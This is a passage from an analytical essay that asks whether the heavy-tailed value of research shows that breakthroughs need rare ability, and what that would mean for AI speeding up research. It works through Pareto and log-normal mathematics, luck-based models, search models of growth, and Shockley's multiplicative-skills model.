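# Does heavy-tailed research value show that breakthroughs need rare ability?

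## The argument from rare breakthroughs to rare ability

The value of research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large outcomes make up much of the total. Most papers change little, while a handful of ideas, such as the germ theory of disease or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, change what every later researcher can do. This pattern matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems already do much of the coding, data analysis and drafting that fills a researcher's week. Forecasters disagree about how much this will speed up progress, particularly towards transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

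One ground for doubt starts from the rarity of great ideas and ends at the rarity of the people able to have them. Written out in full, this rare-ability argument has four steps:

1. A few ideas produced most of the value of research.
2. They were few because few minds could produce them.
3. AI lacks that ability and will not gain it soon.
4. So automating ordinary research will not speed progress much.

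Few people state the whole argument. More often, someone points out how few breakthroughs lie behind modern science or modern AI, and the audience assumes that those breakthroughs needed geniuses. Step 1 is a claim about the historical record, step 2 offers a cause for that record, and step 3 is a forecast about machines, so evidence for one step is not necessarily evidence for the next. Even if only a few people can produce the best ideas, they spend part of their time on coding, analysis and paperwork, and a machine that took over those chores would leave them more time for the rest of their work. The conclusion in step 4 therefore follows only if the chores were never what held them up.

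### Who comes close to holding it

The nearest thing to a published statement of this argument is *The Einstein AI model*, a March 2025 essay by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf estimated that paradigm shifts happen perhaps once or twice a year, that they account for most scientific progress over a century, and that "the rest is mostly noise". He attributed them to skill at asking the right questions and doubting what one has learned. AI developers were instead training and testing their models on hard questions with known answers, which Wolf expected to produce "a country of yes-men on servers".

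That covers most of the four steps, but Wolf adds two reservations. He limits his forecast about AI to what happens "if we just continue on current trends", and he closes the essay by suggesting tests that would reward a model for challenging its own training data. So his version of step 3 concerns a way of training models, which developers can change. His evidence for step 2 is partly autobiographical. He was a straight-A student who became a researcher and found himself mediocre at it, while many of his colleagues had interesting ideas. This is good evidence that research skill differs from exam skill, but weaker evidence that research skill is extremely rare, since those colleagues had at least some of it.

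Wolf was answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who accepts the first half of the argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei put the number of major discoveries in biology at about one a year and guessed that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. He wrote that a tiny number of researchers make them, "often the same people repeatedly", which suggested to him "skill and not random search". He therefore accepts steps 1 and 2, at least for biology, but he rejects step 3. He supposes that AI systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields will run in millions of copies, and infers that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. Amodei has kept to this view. According to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he was 90% confident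 of having such a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. If rare ability is what limits science, a machine that had it would be worth more than almost anything else. The same two premises therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on whether AI can acquire that ability.

Iyer and a co-author rely on the last two steps in a 2026 post, *Does AI speed up research?* They divide empirical research into five stages and find AI useful in data analysis, experimentation and writing. They find that AI helps least with research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing conclusions from the results. They argue that taste differs dramatically between top and marginal researchers "due to power-law dynamics", and that gains in the other stages might therefore not speed up research. They qualify this with "for now" and make an exception for fields such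 as mathematics where a machine can check the answer.

Iyer and the co-author rest part of their case on a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the model, a human and a robot pick apples. The robot is cheap to run and picks everything up to a certain height, after which running it again yields almost nothing. According to the model, AI agents as of March 2026 could find improvements to heavily worked algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labour, but a second run did not add another week's worth. Iyer and the co-author conclude that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model does not quite support that conclusion, because height stands for difficulty and the model, as they describe it, gives no reason to think that higher apples are bigger. Their conclusion needs the further assumption that the ideas hardest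 to find are also the most valuable, which is the point in dispute.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the phrase that sounds most like step 2, though he does not believe that step. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reported his explanation of why companies were offering researchers enormous sums, reportedly more than $1 billion in one case. Altman said the companies were betting that only a handful of algorithmic ideas remained on the way to superintelligence and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could figure them out. In the same interview, he guessed that tens or hundreds of thousands of people in the world are capable of such work, and that some companies had simply gone after "a few shiny names".

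The salaries also don't settle whether breakthroughs need rare ability, because a small advantage in ability can justify a very large offer when the person directs a large budget. Altman mentioned the amount that companies spend on compute, the computing power used to train and test models, as one reason for the high pay. If a company has a compute budget of $10 billion, someone who improves the use of that budget by 1% is worth $100 million.

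### How much a heavy tail holds

Sociologists of science have long debated step 1 in terms of two hypotheses. The Newton hypothesis is that a small number of great scientists do most of what matters. The Ortega hypothesis, named after the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is that breakthroughs rest on a mass of modest work by ordinary researchers. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) tested the two in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* by comparing what highly cited and middling papers cite. If the Newton hypothesis is right, highly cited papers should cite earlier highly cited papers more often than middling papers do; if the Ortega hypothesis is right, both should cite middling work equally often. Citation studies have mostly favoured the Newton hypothesis. This supports step 1 but not step 2, because a citation shows that somebody used a result, not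 how many others could have produced it.

How much the top holds depends on how heavy the tail is, and a little mathematics makes this exact. The simplest heavy-tailed curve is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest possible outcome, the chance that a randomly chosen outcome exceeds *x* is

(*m*/*x*)^α,

where α, the Pareto exponent, sets how fast large outcomes thin out. At α = 2, one outcome in a hundred is more than ten times the minimum, and one in ten thousand is more than a hundred times the minimum. Human height does nothing of the sort: nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else, among adults at least.

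To find the share of the top fraction *p*, first find where that fraction begins. Setting the chance above equal to *p* gives a threshold of *m* · *p*^(−1/α). Adding up all the value above the threshold and dividing by the total then gives

share of the top fraction *p* = *p*^(1−1/α).

The formula holds only for α above 1, because at 1 or below the average is infinite and no fixed share exists. At α = 2, the top 1% hold 0.01^(1/2), or 10%, of the total. At α = 1.5, they hold 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%. The rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of results corresponds to an α of about 1.16. The same shares recur within the tail, so at α = 1.5 the top 1% of the top 1% hold about 22% of the top 1%'s total.

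A small error in α can greatly change the estimated share of results that top performers hold. The best collection of α estimates is Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, an informal literature review from March 2021 that examines how unequal results are across many kinds of work. One of its examples is the number of weeks that authors spend on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list. Two standard software packages, run on the same data, gave exponents equivalent to α = 1.08 and α = 1.20. (The review lists them as 2.08 and 2.20 because it uses the exponent of the density curve, which is one higher.) The top 1% of authors hold 71% of all the weeks if α is 1.08, but 46% if it is 1.20. For the top one in a million, the share falls from 36% to 10%.

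Often the data do not even show that the distribution is Pareto. Daniel and Todd point to a re-examination by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman of 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws, the family to which the Pareto distribution belongs. A power law fit clearly better than the alternatives in only one of the 24. A common alternative is the log-normal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together and can range from nearly equal to extremely unequal. If the logarithm of the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% account for about 9% of the total; if the standard deviation is 0.3, they account for about 2%. Calling research heavy-tailed therefore tells us very little unless we also know how heavy the tail is.

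The review's figures, a selection of which follows, give an idea of the range.

| What is counted | Held by the top 10% | Held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity in startups backed by Y Combinator | no figure | over 80% |
| Weeks on the bestseller list, authors with at least six weeks | 68% | 46% |
| Citations of papers in *Nature*, scientists with roughly above-average counts | 51% | 26% |
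| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
| Career citations of scientists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
| Career papers of the same scientists | 24% | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs such as cook | 31% | 3.7% |
| Output in jobs such as mail carrier | 27% | 3.0% |

Some of the figures come from fitted curves and others from raw data, and they cover different populations. Daniel and Todd warn that the more selected a group is, the heavier its tail tends to look, so the rows for *Nature* and for whole careers are not directly comparable. Even so, the differences are large. Startup equity is close to winner-takes-all, career citations are much less so, and the number of papers a scientist writes is about as unequal as the output of cooks.

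Step 1 concerns the value of ideas, meaning how much progress follows from an idea once somebody has found it and others use it. None of the rows measures this. They count money, papers, citations and weeks on a list, mostly by person. Citations are a rough stand-in at best. In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a summary of the same review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Todd points out that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability were not, for instance if everyone cites whichever paper already has the most citations. Step 1 is probably still true, though the size of the effect is a guess. Amodei's list of biological methods is persuasive, and the methods that have cut the cost of training AI models seem to have a similar distribution.

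### Looking back and looking ahead

All those shares describe ex-post differences, which an observer sees once the results are in. An ex-ante difference is one that somebody could have predicted from what was known beforehand about the people or projects. The two can differ by any amount. Step 2 is about ability, which a person has before the discovery, so the evidence that bears on it is ex-ante.

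Daniel and Todd show this with a lottery in which each ticket has the same small chance of a large prize and players buy different numbers of tickets. The winnings end up extremely unequal. But the best prediction of a player's winnings before the draw is proportional to the number of tickets they bought, so the predictions are distributed exactly like the ticket purchases. If most players buy about the same number, their predicted winnings are nearly equal, however unequal the actual winnings are.

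In general, let a result *Y* be the product of something measurable, *X*, and something independent of it that nobody can measure, *L*. Then the expected result for a person whose *X* is known is

E[*Y* | *X*] = *X* · E[*L*].

The last factor is the same for everybody, so predictions vary only as much as *X* varies. Suppose scientific success were intelligence times luck, with intelligence following a bell curve and luck heavy-tailed. Success would be heavy-tailed and would correlate with intelligence, but the predictable part would still follow the bell curve, so nobody's predicted success would be far above everyone else's. A correlation between talent and achievement, which nobody seriously denies, is therefore not enough to establish step 2.

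Of the fields Daniel and Todd reviewed, science had the best evidence of predictable differences. They used a model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues had fitted to the careers of 2,887 physicists. In this model, a paper's citations are the product of a lasting factor specific to the scientist and a luck factor drawn anew for each paper. Daniel and Todd calculated that the top 1% of luck draws account for 8.7% of the total luck, while the top 1% of scientists, ranked by the lasting factor, account for 3.1% of that factor's total. The top 1% of a bell curve cut in half at its peak would account for slightly more, 3.6%. So the top 1% of these physicists could expect about three times the average number of citations per paper. That difference is large and valuable, and it accumulates over a long career while luck averages out, but it is far from a case of a few people being able to do what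 others cannot.

A second piece of evidence comes from mathematics. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, each additional point out of 42 was associated with 4.5% more citations later in life. Compounded over the whole scale, that is a roughly sixfold difference between the lowest and highest scores. These contestants were already exceptional, so in this case ability does predict citations even in the extreme tail.

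Daniel and Todd still guessed that heavy-tailed ex-ante differences are common in complex work. They said that this guess rested more on general impressions than on the studies they had read, that their search had made them slightly less confident in it, and that the usual arguments for it are "often too quick". Five years later, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis studied fighter aces, research grant winners and Olympic athletes in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*. They start from the observation that it is still unclear when heavy-tailed success signals runaway dominance and when it signals skill that has had a fair chance to accumulate.

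Weak prediction leaves step 2 unproved but does not refute it. If an important ability does not show up in test scores or early publications, its effects will look like luck to anyone who relies on those measures.

### Four quantities in place of one

Much of the appeal of the rare-ability argument comes from the word "big" in "big idea", which can mean several things at once. A big idea may be valuable, or it may be cognitively difficult, meaning that a person or machine would need rare ability to produce it with the knowledge and tools of the time. It may also be hard to recognise as worth trying before anyone has tried it, or take a lot of resources to test. Any of the last three can delay a valuable idea for decades, but only cognitive difficulty has to do with rare ability.

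Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that biology is short of cleverness, but sorted this way, they don't all clearly point to ability. The same few people make discovery after discovery, which does suggest ability, but also the effect of whatever money and reputation the first discovery brought them. Biologists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system from the 1980s, but it took 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. That may have been a hard thought, or an easy one that few people had occasion to think. The scientific community was slow to support promising directions such as mRNA vaccines, but in that case the idea already existed and the difficulty was recognising its worth. Successful projects were often "scrappy", or afterthoughts that nobody expected much from, so they were presumably cheap to test, and people had again judged their worth poorly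 beforehand.

People have some ability to make that judgement. The Canadian Inventors Assistance Program rates inventions for a fee, and many inventors continue despite a bad rating, so the ratings can be checked against results. According to Daniel and Todd, 55% of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially, and none of those with the lowest rating did. But identifying bad inventions is easier than identifying the one idea in a thousand that will transform a field, and commercial success is a modest standard.

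The main obstacle to a breakthrough can be the difficulty of testing ideas. Amodei remarks that particle physicists are very ingenious and have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose among them. In machine learning, the difficulty of testing ideas also makes good ones hard to recognize. *Brains and backprop*, a 2018 blog post, describes a field in which testing a new idea could occupy a graphics processor for weeks or years, and in which the right algorithm may not work at all if its settings are slightly wrong or it has slightly too little compute. A good idea can therefore fail its first test and look like a bad one. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio persisted for decades with neural networks trained by backpropagation, a method of tracing an error back through the network to find which connections to adjust, before most of their colleagues stopped thinking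 them misguided. The method had been known since the 1980s, so for most of that time researchers didn't have to invent it, but they did have to believe in it and have machines large enough to show that it worked.

In the discussion below *Brains and backprop*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that while writing about safety he had independently arrived at both the algorithm behind AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. He took this as evidence that the ideas "aren't that hard", and thought that the credit should go to whoever gets such an idea working. He also found it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could have come close to the state of the art in three years. These are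 one person's recollection and guess, and Christiano is not an average thinker, but they are what one would expect if the means of making the ideas work, rather than the ideas themselves, had been scarce.

The value of a result and the difficulty of achieving it can be completely unrelated, so neither can be reliably inferred from the other alone. A winning lottery ticket may be worth millions, but buying it took no more skill than buying a losing one. Winners are rare because the organisers print few winning tickets. By contrast, a chess problem that only ten people alive can solve requires very rare ability, but its solution may have no value beyond the pleasure it gives them.

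There may be good reasons why valuable research ideas tend to be hard, the most obvious being that people have already taken the easy ones. But heavy-tailed value alone doesn't establish this, and the share of value that AI systems can capture depends on it. Suppose that 1,000 ideas remain to be found, that ten of them hold half of all the value, and that AI can reach the easiest 900. If difficulty is unrelated to value, AI can reach nine of the ten on average, and it gets an average of nine tenths of the total value. A heavier tail makes the outcome more variable, because missing one big idea loses more value, but it doesn't change the average. If instead all ten are among the hundred hardest, AI still reaches 900 ideas, but they hold only about 45% of the total value.

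The distribution of value is the same in both cases, but the difficulty of the most valuable ideas differs, and measuring how much of the value the top 1% hold cannot show how difficult those ideas were. Step 2 requires that most of the most valuable ideas were also ones that few minds could have conceived with the knowledge and tools of their time. The conclusion about AI requires the same to be true of ideas that nobody has found yet.

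## How luck alone produces a few enormous successes

Even if step 2 of the rare-ability argument were false and every researcher had the same ability, their results could still look like the work of a few geniuses among many mediocrities. We can model each attempt at an idea as a random draw from a distribution of values. Everyone draws from the same distribution, so nothing about the researcher affects the result.

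### A thousand identical researchers

Suppose 1,000 researchers each get one draw from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum value of 1. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the formulas for what to expect. The median researcher gets about 1.6. A few very large results pull the expected value of a draw up to 3, and about 81% of the researchers fall below it. The winner typically gets about 128, which is about 80 times the median, while the runner-up gets 71 and the third-placed researcher 52. These differences are due to luck alone, though a biographer could easily credit the winner's success to some unusual habit.

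The winner's lead is itself largely a matter of chance. In one run out of ten, the winner gets more than 450. The lead also grows with the number of people taking part. According to *Power-laws in economy and finance*, the ratio of the largest value to the typical one grows as *N*^(1/α) in a population of *N*. With a million identical researchers instead of a thousand, the winner would get about 8,000 times as much as the median researcher. The most successful researchers in a large scientific community will therefore look more impressive than those in a small one, even if the large community's members are no more able.

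When luck alone decides the results, the same people rarely succeed twice. If everyone draws again, the previous winner has a one in 1,000 chance of winning, and there is only about a 10% chance that any of the previous top ten will return to the top ten. The repeated discoveries that Amodei pointed to are therefore some evidence of ability, even if early success helped to cause them, but the inequality of the results is not.

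Luck evens out over a career, but slowly. If each of the 1,000 researchers gets 20 draws, the expected total for each is 60, while the luckiest career typically totals about 1,000, nearly all of it from a single attempt. If the draws came from a bell curve instead of the Pareto distribution, the totals would be nearly equal. So if the tail is this heavy, one enormous discovery in an otherwise ordinary career is weak evidence of unusual ability.

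This simulation assumes the inequality it produces, because it draws from a Pareto distribution. But chance can also produce a Pareto distribution from much less extreme random events. Klebanov and Kuvaeva (2023), in *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences*, imagine investors with equal talent and equal starting capital. Each period multiplies an investor's money by a random factor, and at some random moment the business stops being profitable. If the chance of stopping is small and the same in every period, the final sums approach a Pareto distribution. They describe a similar process for citations and conclude that citation counts are meaningless as a measure of scientific value. That goes too far, because showing that luck could produce the distribution doesn't show that luck was the only cause.

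*Talent vs Luck* (2018) adds differences in talent. Its simulated people have talent that follows a bell curve, and they encounter lucky and unlucky events at random. An unlucky event halves a person's capital, and a lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent. The richest were almost never the most talented. In *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck Model* (2019), Challet, Pluchino and colleagues removed the unlucky events and still got a heavy tail. In their run with 10,000 people, most met between two and ten lucky events and nobody met more than 18. Even this narrow range can produce large differences in capital, because two doublings multiply it by four and ten multiply it by 1,024. When they gave everyone perfect talent, they got a log-normal distribution.

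Talent helps in this model. Average talent is 0.6, so a lucky event multiplies the average person's expected capital by 1.6. About one person in 50 has a talent above 0.8, and at 0.8 the factor is 1.8. After ten lucky events each, a person with a talent of 0.8 can expect about 3.2 times as much capital as a person of average talent. That difference is small compared with the gap between people who met ten lucky events and people who met two.

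### Trading ability for attempts

Progress in a field often depends on the best idea anyone has found, since nobody needs the second-best method. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) proves that if independent attempts are draws from almost any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best of the first *N* is about 1/*N*, apart from some random variation. The typical best value *Z* is therefore the value that one draw in *N* exceeds.

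For a Pareto distribution with minimum *m*, this means setting (*m*/*Z*)^α equal to 1/*N*, which gives

*Z* = *m* · *N*^(1/α).

The exponential distribution has a much thinner tail. If the average draw is *μ*, the chance of exceeding *x* is *e*^(−*x*/*μ*). Setting this equal to 1/*N* gives

*Z* = *μ* · ln *N*.

If results follow a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, going from 1,000 attempts to a million raises the best result a hundredfold. With an exponential tail, the best result only doubles.

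Now let ability differ, and suppose that an abler researcher's draws are all *q* times as large. Under a Pareto tail, the best of that researcher's *N* attempts is typically *q* · *m* · *N*^(1/α). An ordinary researcher who makes *M* attempts typically gets *m* · *M*^(1/α). The two are equal when

*M* = *q*^α · *N*.

So multiplying ability by *q* has the same effect as making *q*^α times as many attempts. At α = 2, someone twice as able is equivalent to four ordinary researchers, and at α = 1.5 to fewer than three. This ratio doesn't depend on how many attempts people have already made.

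Under an exponential tail, the abler researcher's best result from *N* attempts is typically *q* · *μ* · ln *N*, and the ordinary researcher needs *N*^*q* attempts to match it. If *q* is 2, the ordinary researcher needs 100 attempts to match the abler one's ten, and a million to match 1,000. Even if the abler researcher is only 10% better, the ordinary one needs about twice as many attempts at *N* = 1,000, compared with 15% more under a Pareto tail with α = 1.5.

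The following table gives the typical best result as a multiple of the average draw, and the factor by which the number of attempts must grow to match a doubling of ability.

| Distribution of values | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | To match doubled ability at 1,000 attempts | At a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 33 | 3,300 | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 16 | 500 | 4 times | 4 times |
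| Log-normal, standard deviation of the logarithm 1 | 13 | 70 | 13 times | 39 times |
| Exponential | 7 | 14 | 1,000 times | a million times |

The heavier the tail, the more easily an organisation can make up for a lack of ability by making more attempts. This is the reverse of the rare-ability argument, in which a heavy tail is a sign that only exceptional people matter. If value is as concentrated as that argument requires, many mediocre attempts are a good substitute for a few excellent ones. More attempts cannot make up for a lack of ability when results are fairly equal.

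The exchange rate between ability and attempts is hard to estimate in practice. For 1,000 attempts, the log-normal row and the row for α = 2 have similar best results, but doubling ability has the same effect as making 13 times as many attempts in the log-normal row and four times as many in the α = 2 row. As the re-examined data sets in the previous section showed, researchers often cannot tell the two kinds of distribution apart.

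The table applies if ability multiplies every draw. Suppose instead that ability makes the tail heavier, so that the abler researcher draws with α = 1.5 and everyone else with α = 2. Then matching 1,000 of the abler researcher's attempts takes 10,000 ordinary ones, and matching a million takes 100 million. Ability might also be a threshold, so that most people could never reach some ideas, however many attempts they made. The rare-ability argument depends on something like a threshold, and evidence for it would have to come from somewhere other than the spread of results, since identical researchers can produce the same spread.

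A company may sensibly pay more for talent in a field with a heavy tail, because doubling a very large best result adds more value than doubling a modest one. But it could also get the same improvement from three or four times as many attempts, if that many are possible.

### Research as a search

Economists use the same mathematics to explain growth. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In this model, equally able researchers draw new production techniques at random, and a technique is useful only if it beats the best one already available.

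An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), shows why success becomes rarer. The first idea in a line of research is always a record. The second has a 1/2 chance of beating it, and the hundredth has a 1/100 chance of beating all the earlier ones, whatever the distribution of quality. These chances add up to an average of about 7.5 records in the first 1,000 ideas and about 14.4 in the first million. The number of researchers must therefore keep growing just to keep the number of records per year constant. People who enter a field early set most of its records because they have few earlier ideas to beat, and their successors may look less able just because they arrived later.

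How much a new record adds depends on the tail of the distribution. Kortum proves that the average percentage improvement from a new record stays the same as a field advances only if the distribution is Pareto. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of accumulated attempts divided by α. So if automation multiplied accumulated attempts by ten and α were 1.5, the best technique would become about 4.6 times as good. Growth would then return to its old rate unless attempts kept growing faster than before.

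Kortum's own reading of the evidence suggests that the number of attempts matters less. In the model, a 1% increase in accumulated research raises productivity by 1/α per cent, and econometric estimates of that figure were generally below 0.1. Taken literally, these estimates put α above 10, so doubling ability would help more than making 1,000 times as many attempts. But they concern average quality across many products, and a technique that makes a product only 5% better can be extremely valuable if the whole world uses it. The estimates may also be too low, since they imply that industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. Still, a heavy tail in money or citations does not guarantee a heavy tail in the quality that researchers are trying to improve.

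Jones doubts that the Pareto tail is needed. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and *n* ingredients can form 2^*n* different recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of possible attempts. Attempts can then multiply fast enough to sustain growth even under an exponential tail. The exchange rate in the last row of the table is also less severe than it looks, because doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes. Jones adds that the numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers per year have all risen substantially, which fits many small improvements better than Kortum's constant flow of large ones.

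But somebody has to evaluate the recipes. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof, on hearing how many combinations exist, asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". In an earlier model by Martin Weitzman, the number of potential ideas rises so fast that economic growth depends entirely on how many of them people can process.

It is also odd to describe research as drawing forever from one fixed distribution, because researchers learn from earlier discoveries where to look next. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, points out that with a constant number of researchers the frequency of innovation would fall towards zero, because they "keep searching through the same old distribution". The published version of the model allows for this learning by letting the distribution improve as research accumulates.

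Whether there is anything to learn depends on the subject. Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft from August 2025, pictures the possible choices as places on a map whose quality nobody knows until they visit. The map can have one of three kinds of terrain:

- On a random landscape, the quality of each place is independent of the quality of every other. Discovering new viruses, species or planets is like this, and so is working out the exact sequence of a genome.
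- On a rugged landscape, nearby places are similar but distant ones are unrelated. The best guess about a new place depends only on its nearest explored neighbours.
- On a regular landscape, a hidden structure connects distant places, so that many observations together allow predictions about somewhere quite different. Cunningham's examples are protein folding and finding candidate drugs.

On a random landscape, greater intelligence helps only with remembering which places one has already tried. Results from those places give no information about the others, so every untried place has the same expected quality, and the order of visits doesn't change the chances of success. A genius and someone choosing at random have the same prospects if each tries 100 different places. Intelligence helps only a little on a rugged landscape, because the rule for extrapolating from neighbours is fairly simple.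 A cleverer explorer can keep doing better only on a regular landscape, by noticing patterns that others have missed.

Cunningham infers that AI won't help at all with a random landscape, because the speed of testing limits progress there. This is true if AI contributes only cleverness, but a robot laboratory with no cleverness would still help a great deal if it doubled the number of tests.

Few interesting problems are completely random. Cunningham notes that if they were, a caveman would have been as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Most real search seems directed, even Edison's trials of light bulb filaments. So the simulation of identical researchers can't fully describe science, and the ability factor *q* in the previous section assumes some structure that an able person can exploit. But a machine might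 also learn the structure that people can learn. The rare-ability argument holds only if the landscape is regular enough to reward rare human insight, yet AI systems can't learn that regularity from the results of millions of experiments. This is possible, but a heavy tail isn't evidence for it, because Cunningham's random landscape can have a tail of any weight.

### When attempts are alike, costly or hard to judge

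The argument that many attempts can substitute for ability assumes that the attempts are independent, that testing them takes few resources, and that people can recognise the best one. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI.

Copies of one model have learned from the same data and tend to produce similar ideas. If every 100 proposals restate one idea, a million proposals count as only 10,000 independent attempts, and at α = 2 the best result is a tenth as good as it would be if all million were independent. Human researchers duplicate each other's work too, and Jones allows for this by raising the number of researchers to a power that may be less than one. If that power were one half, 10,000 times as many researchers would count as only 100 times as many. AI may duplicate more than humans do. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were substantially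 more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas.

Duplication wastes effort, but enough attempts can make up for it. It would be more serious if the model would never generate the best idea. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, finds that more thorough search improves results but remains confined to what a single model can represent. It suggests combining several models trained in different fields. An easier remedy may be to give the model less information. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) reports that detailed information about a task anchors language models to familiar mechanisms, and that withholding some of it during idea generation makes creative proposals more likely. If that result holds widely, some of the sameness comes from how people use the models and is fairly easy to fix.

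Generating more ideas also helps little when tests are expensive. In the formulas above, *N* counts only tested attempts, so with a fixed testing budget, a machine that proposes a thousand times as many ideas leaves *N* unchanged. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an AI system that generated and evaluated about ten ideas for each paper it tried to improve on, and one of them worked. It contrasts this with the more ambitious DeepScientist, which produced about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to real innovations. One success in about 240 would be excellent if each test took a minute on a laptop, but nobody could afford that many tests if each meant training a large model or running a clinical trial. Scarce compute already limits experiments in AI research.

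Predicting which ideas will work is valuable when tests are expensive. Suppose a researcher or a program could discard nine tenths of all proposals without testing them and never lose a good one. This would be like running ten times as many tests, which at α = 2 is worth as much as multiplying ability by about 3.2. Such prediction is a large part of what people mean by research taste. It is also the best reason so far to think that breakthroughs might need rare ability, because researchers who can run only a few tests need taste to choose them. Cunningham uses the same reasoning to reject the view, which he attributes to the AI researchers Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, that AI will be useful only where evaluation is cheap. A system that predicts well is useful for drugs or large training runs because each trial costs so much. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, a program learned from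 the outcomes of past proposals which new ones deserved an expensive check, so machines can learn at least some of this skill.

Finally, a valuable idea is useful only if people can recognise it. Suppose the value of ideas follows the log-normal distribution in the table, and the test used to judge them has a log-normal error that varies as much as the value does. The best of 1,000 ideas is typically worth 22 times the median idea, but the idea that scores highest on this test is typically worth only about nine times the median, because a high score reflects a lucky error as much as real value. One would have to test about 160,000 ideas for the top scorer to be worth 22 times the median.

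AI systems make this problem worse by producing ideas that look good. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that hypotheses that seem novel often fail in rigorous experiments, and proposes markets in which AI agents would price ideas before anyone pays to test them. Prices would help only if the agents knew something about which ideas work, so a market would still depend on good judgement. Good ideas can also fail early tests, as the neural network methods did because they lacked compute or the right settings. Automated research should therefore go fastest where results can be checked exactly, as with a mathematical proof or the running time of a program. Even there, somebody must still judge how much a correct proof or a faster program matters.

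## How small differences grow into large ones

Researchers differ in ability, but small differences can produce very unequal results. Skills can multiply one another, employers can pay far more for the best person than for the next best, and early success can bring money and attention that lead to more success. To the extent that these processes explain why so few people stand out, step 2 of the rare-ability argument overstates how unusual those people are.

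### Skills that multiply

A 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley found that some staff at research laboratories published at least fifty times as fast as others, a much wider gap than in how fast people run a mile. The publication rates were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve.

Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes eight abilities: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, having the determination to submit the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. In this model, output is proportional to

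*F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*₈,

where each *F* measures one of the abilities. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight publishes 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. Someone who is only 10% better at all eight still publishes about twice as much.

Few people are well above average at all eight abilities, even though none of the abilities is rare. Suppose that the abilities are independent and log-normal, and that a person one standard deviation above the median at any one of them is 50% better than the median. Then 15.9% of people are at least that good at any given ability, but only one in 2.5 million is that good at all eight. Far more people, about one in 430, publish at least 26 times as much as the median researcher, because great strength in some abilities can make up for ordinary levels of others. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, 15.9% of people would publish that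 much. So how rare high productivity is in this model depends on how closely the abilities are correlated.

Much smaller differences are enough to match real careers. If a person one standard deviation above the median in an ability is about 23% better at it than the median person, eight such independent abilities reproduce the shares of papers that Daniel and Todd gave for scientists with long careers.

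Shockley took the regular shape of the distribution as a sign of some basic mental attribute, and suggested this attribute might be the number of ideas a person can hold in mind at once. If an invention combines four ideas, someone who can hold four has one combination to consider, while holding five gives five combinations and holding six gives 15. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, finds the roots of Shockley's later eugenics in this paper. But the multiplication doesn't depend on any such attribute. People can learn to write, take criticism and resubmit a rejected paper, and a laboratory can supply some of these skills through an editor or a good supervisor.

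### Why pay exaggerates differences in quality

AI researchers differ even more in pay than Shockley's laboratory staff did in publications. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives rough estimates of annual pay: about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for an ordinary researcher at a leading company, and over $30 million for the best-paid people there. Epoch AI argues that large pay gaps would appear even if the best researchers were only slightly better than the rest, so someone paid hundreds of times as much as a postdoc need not be hundreds of times better.

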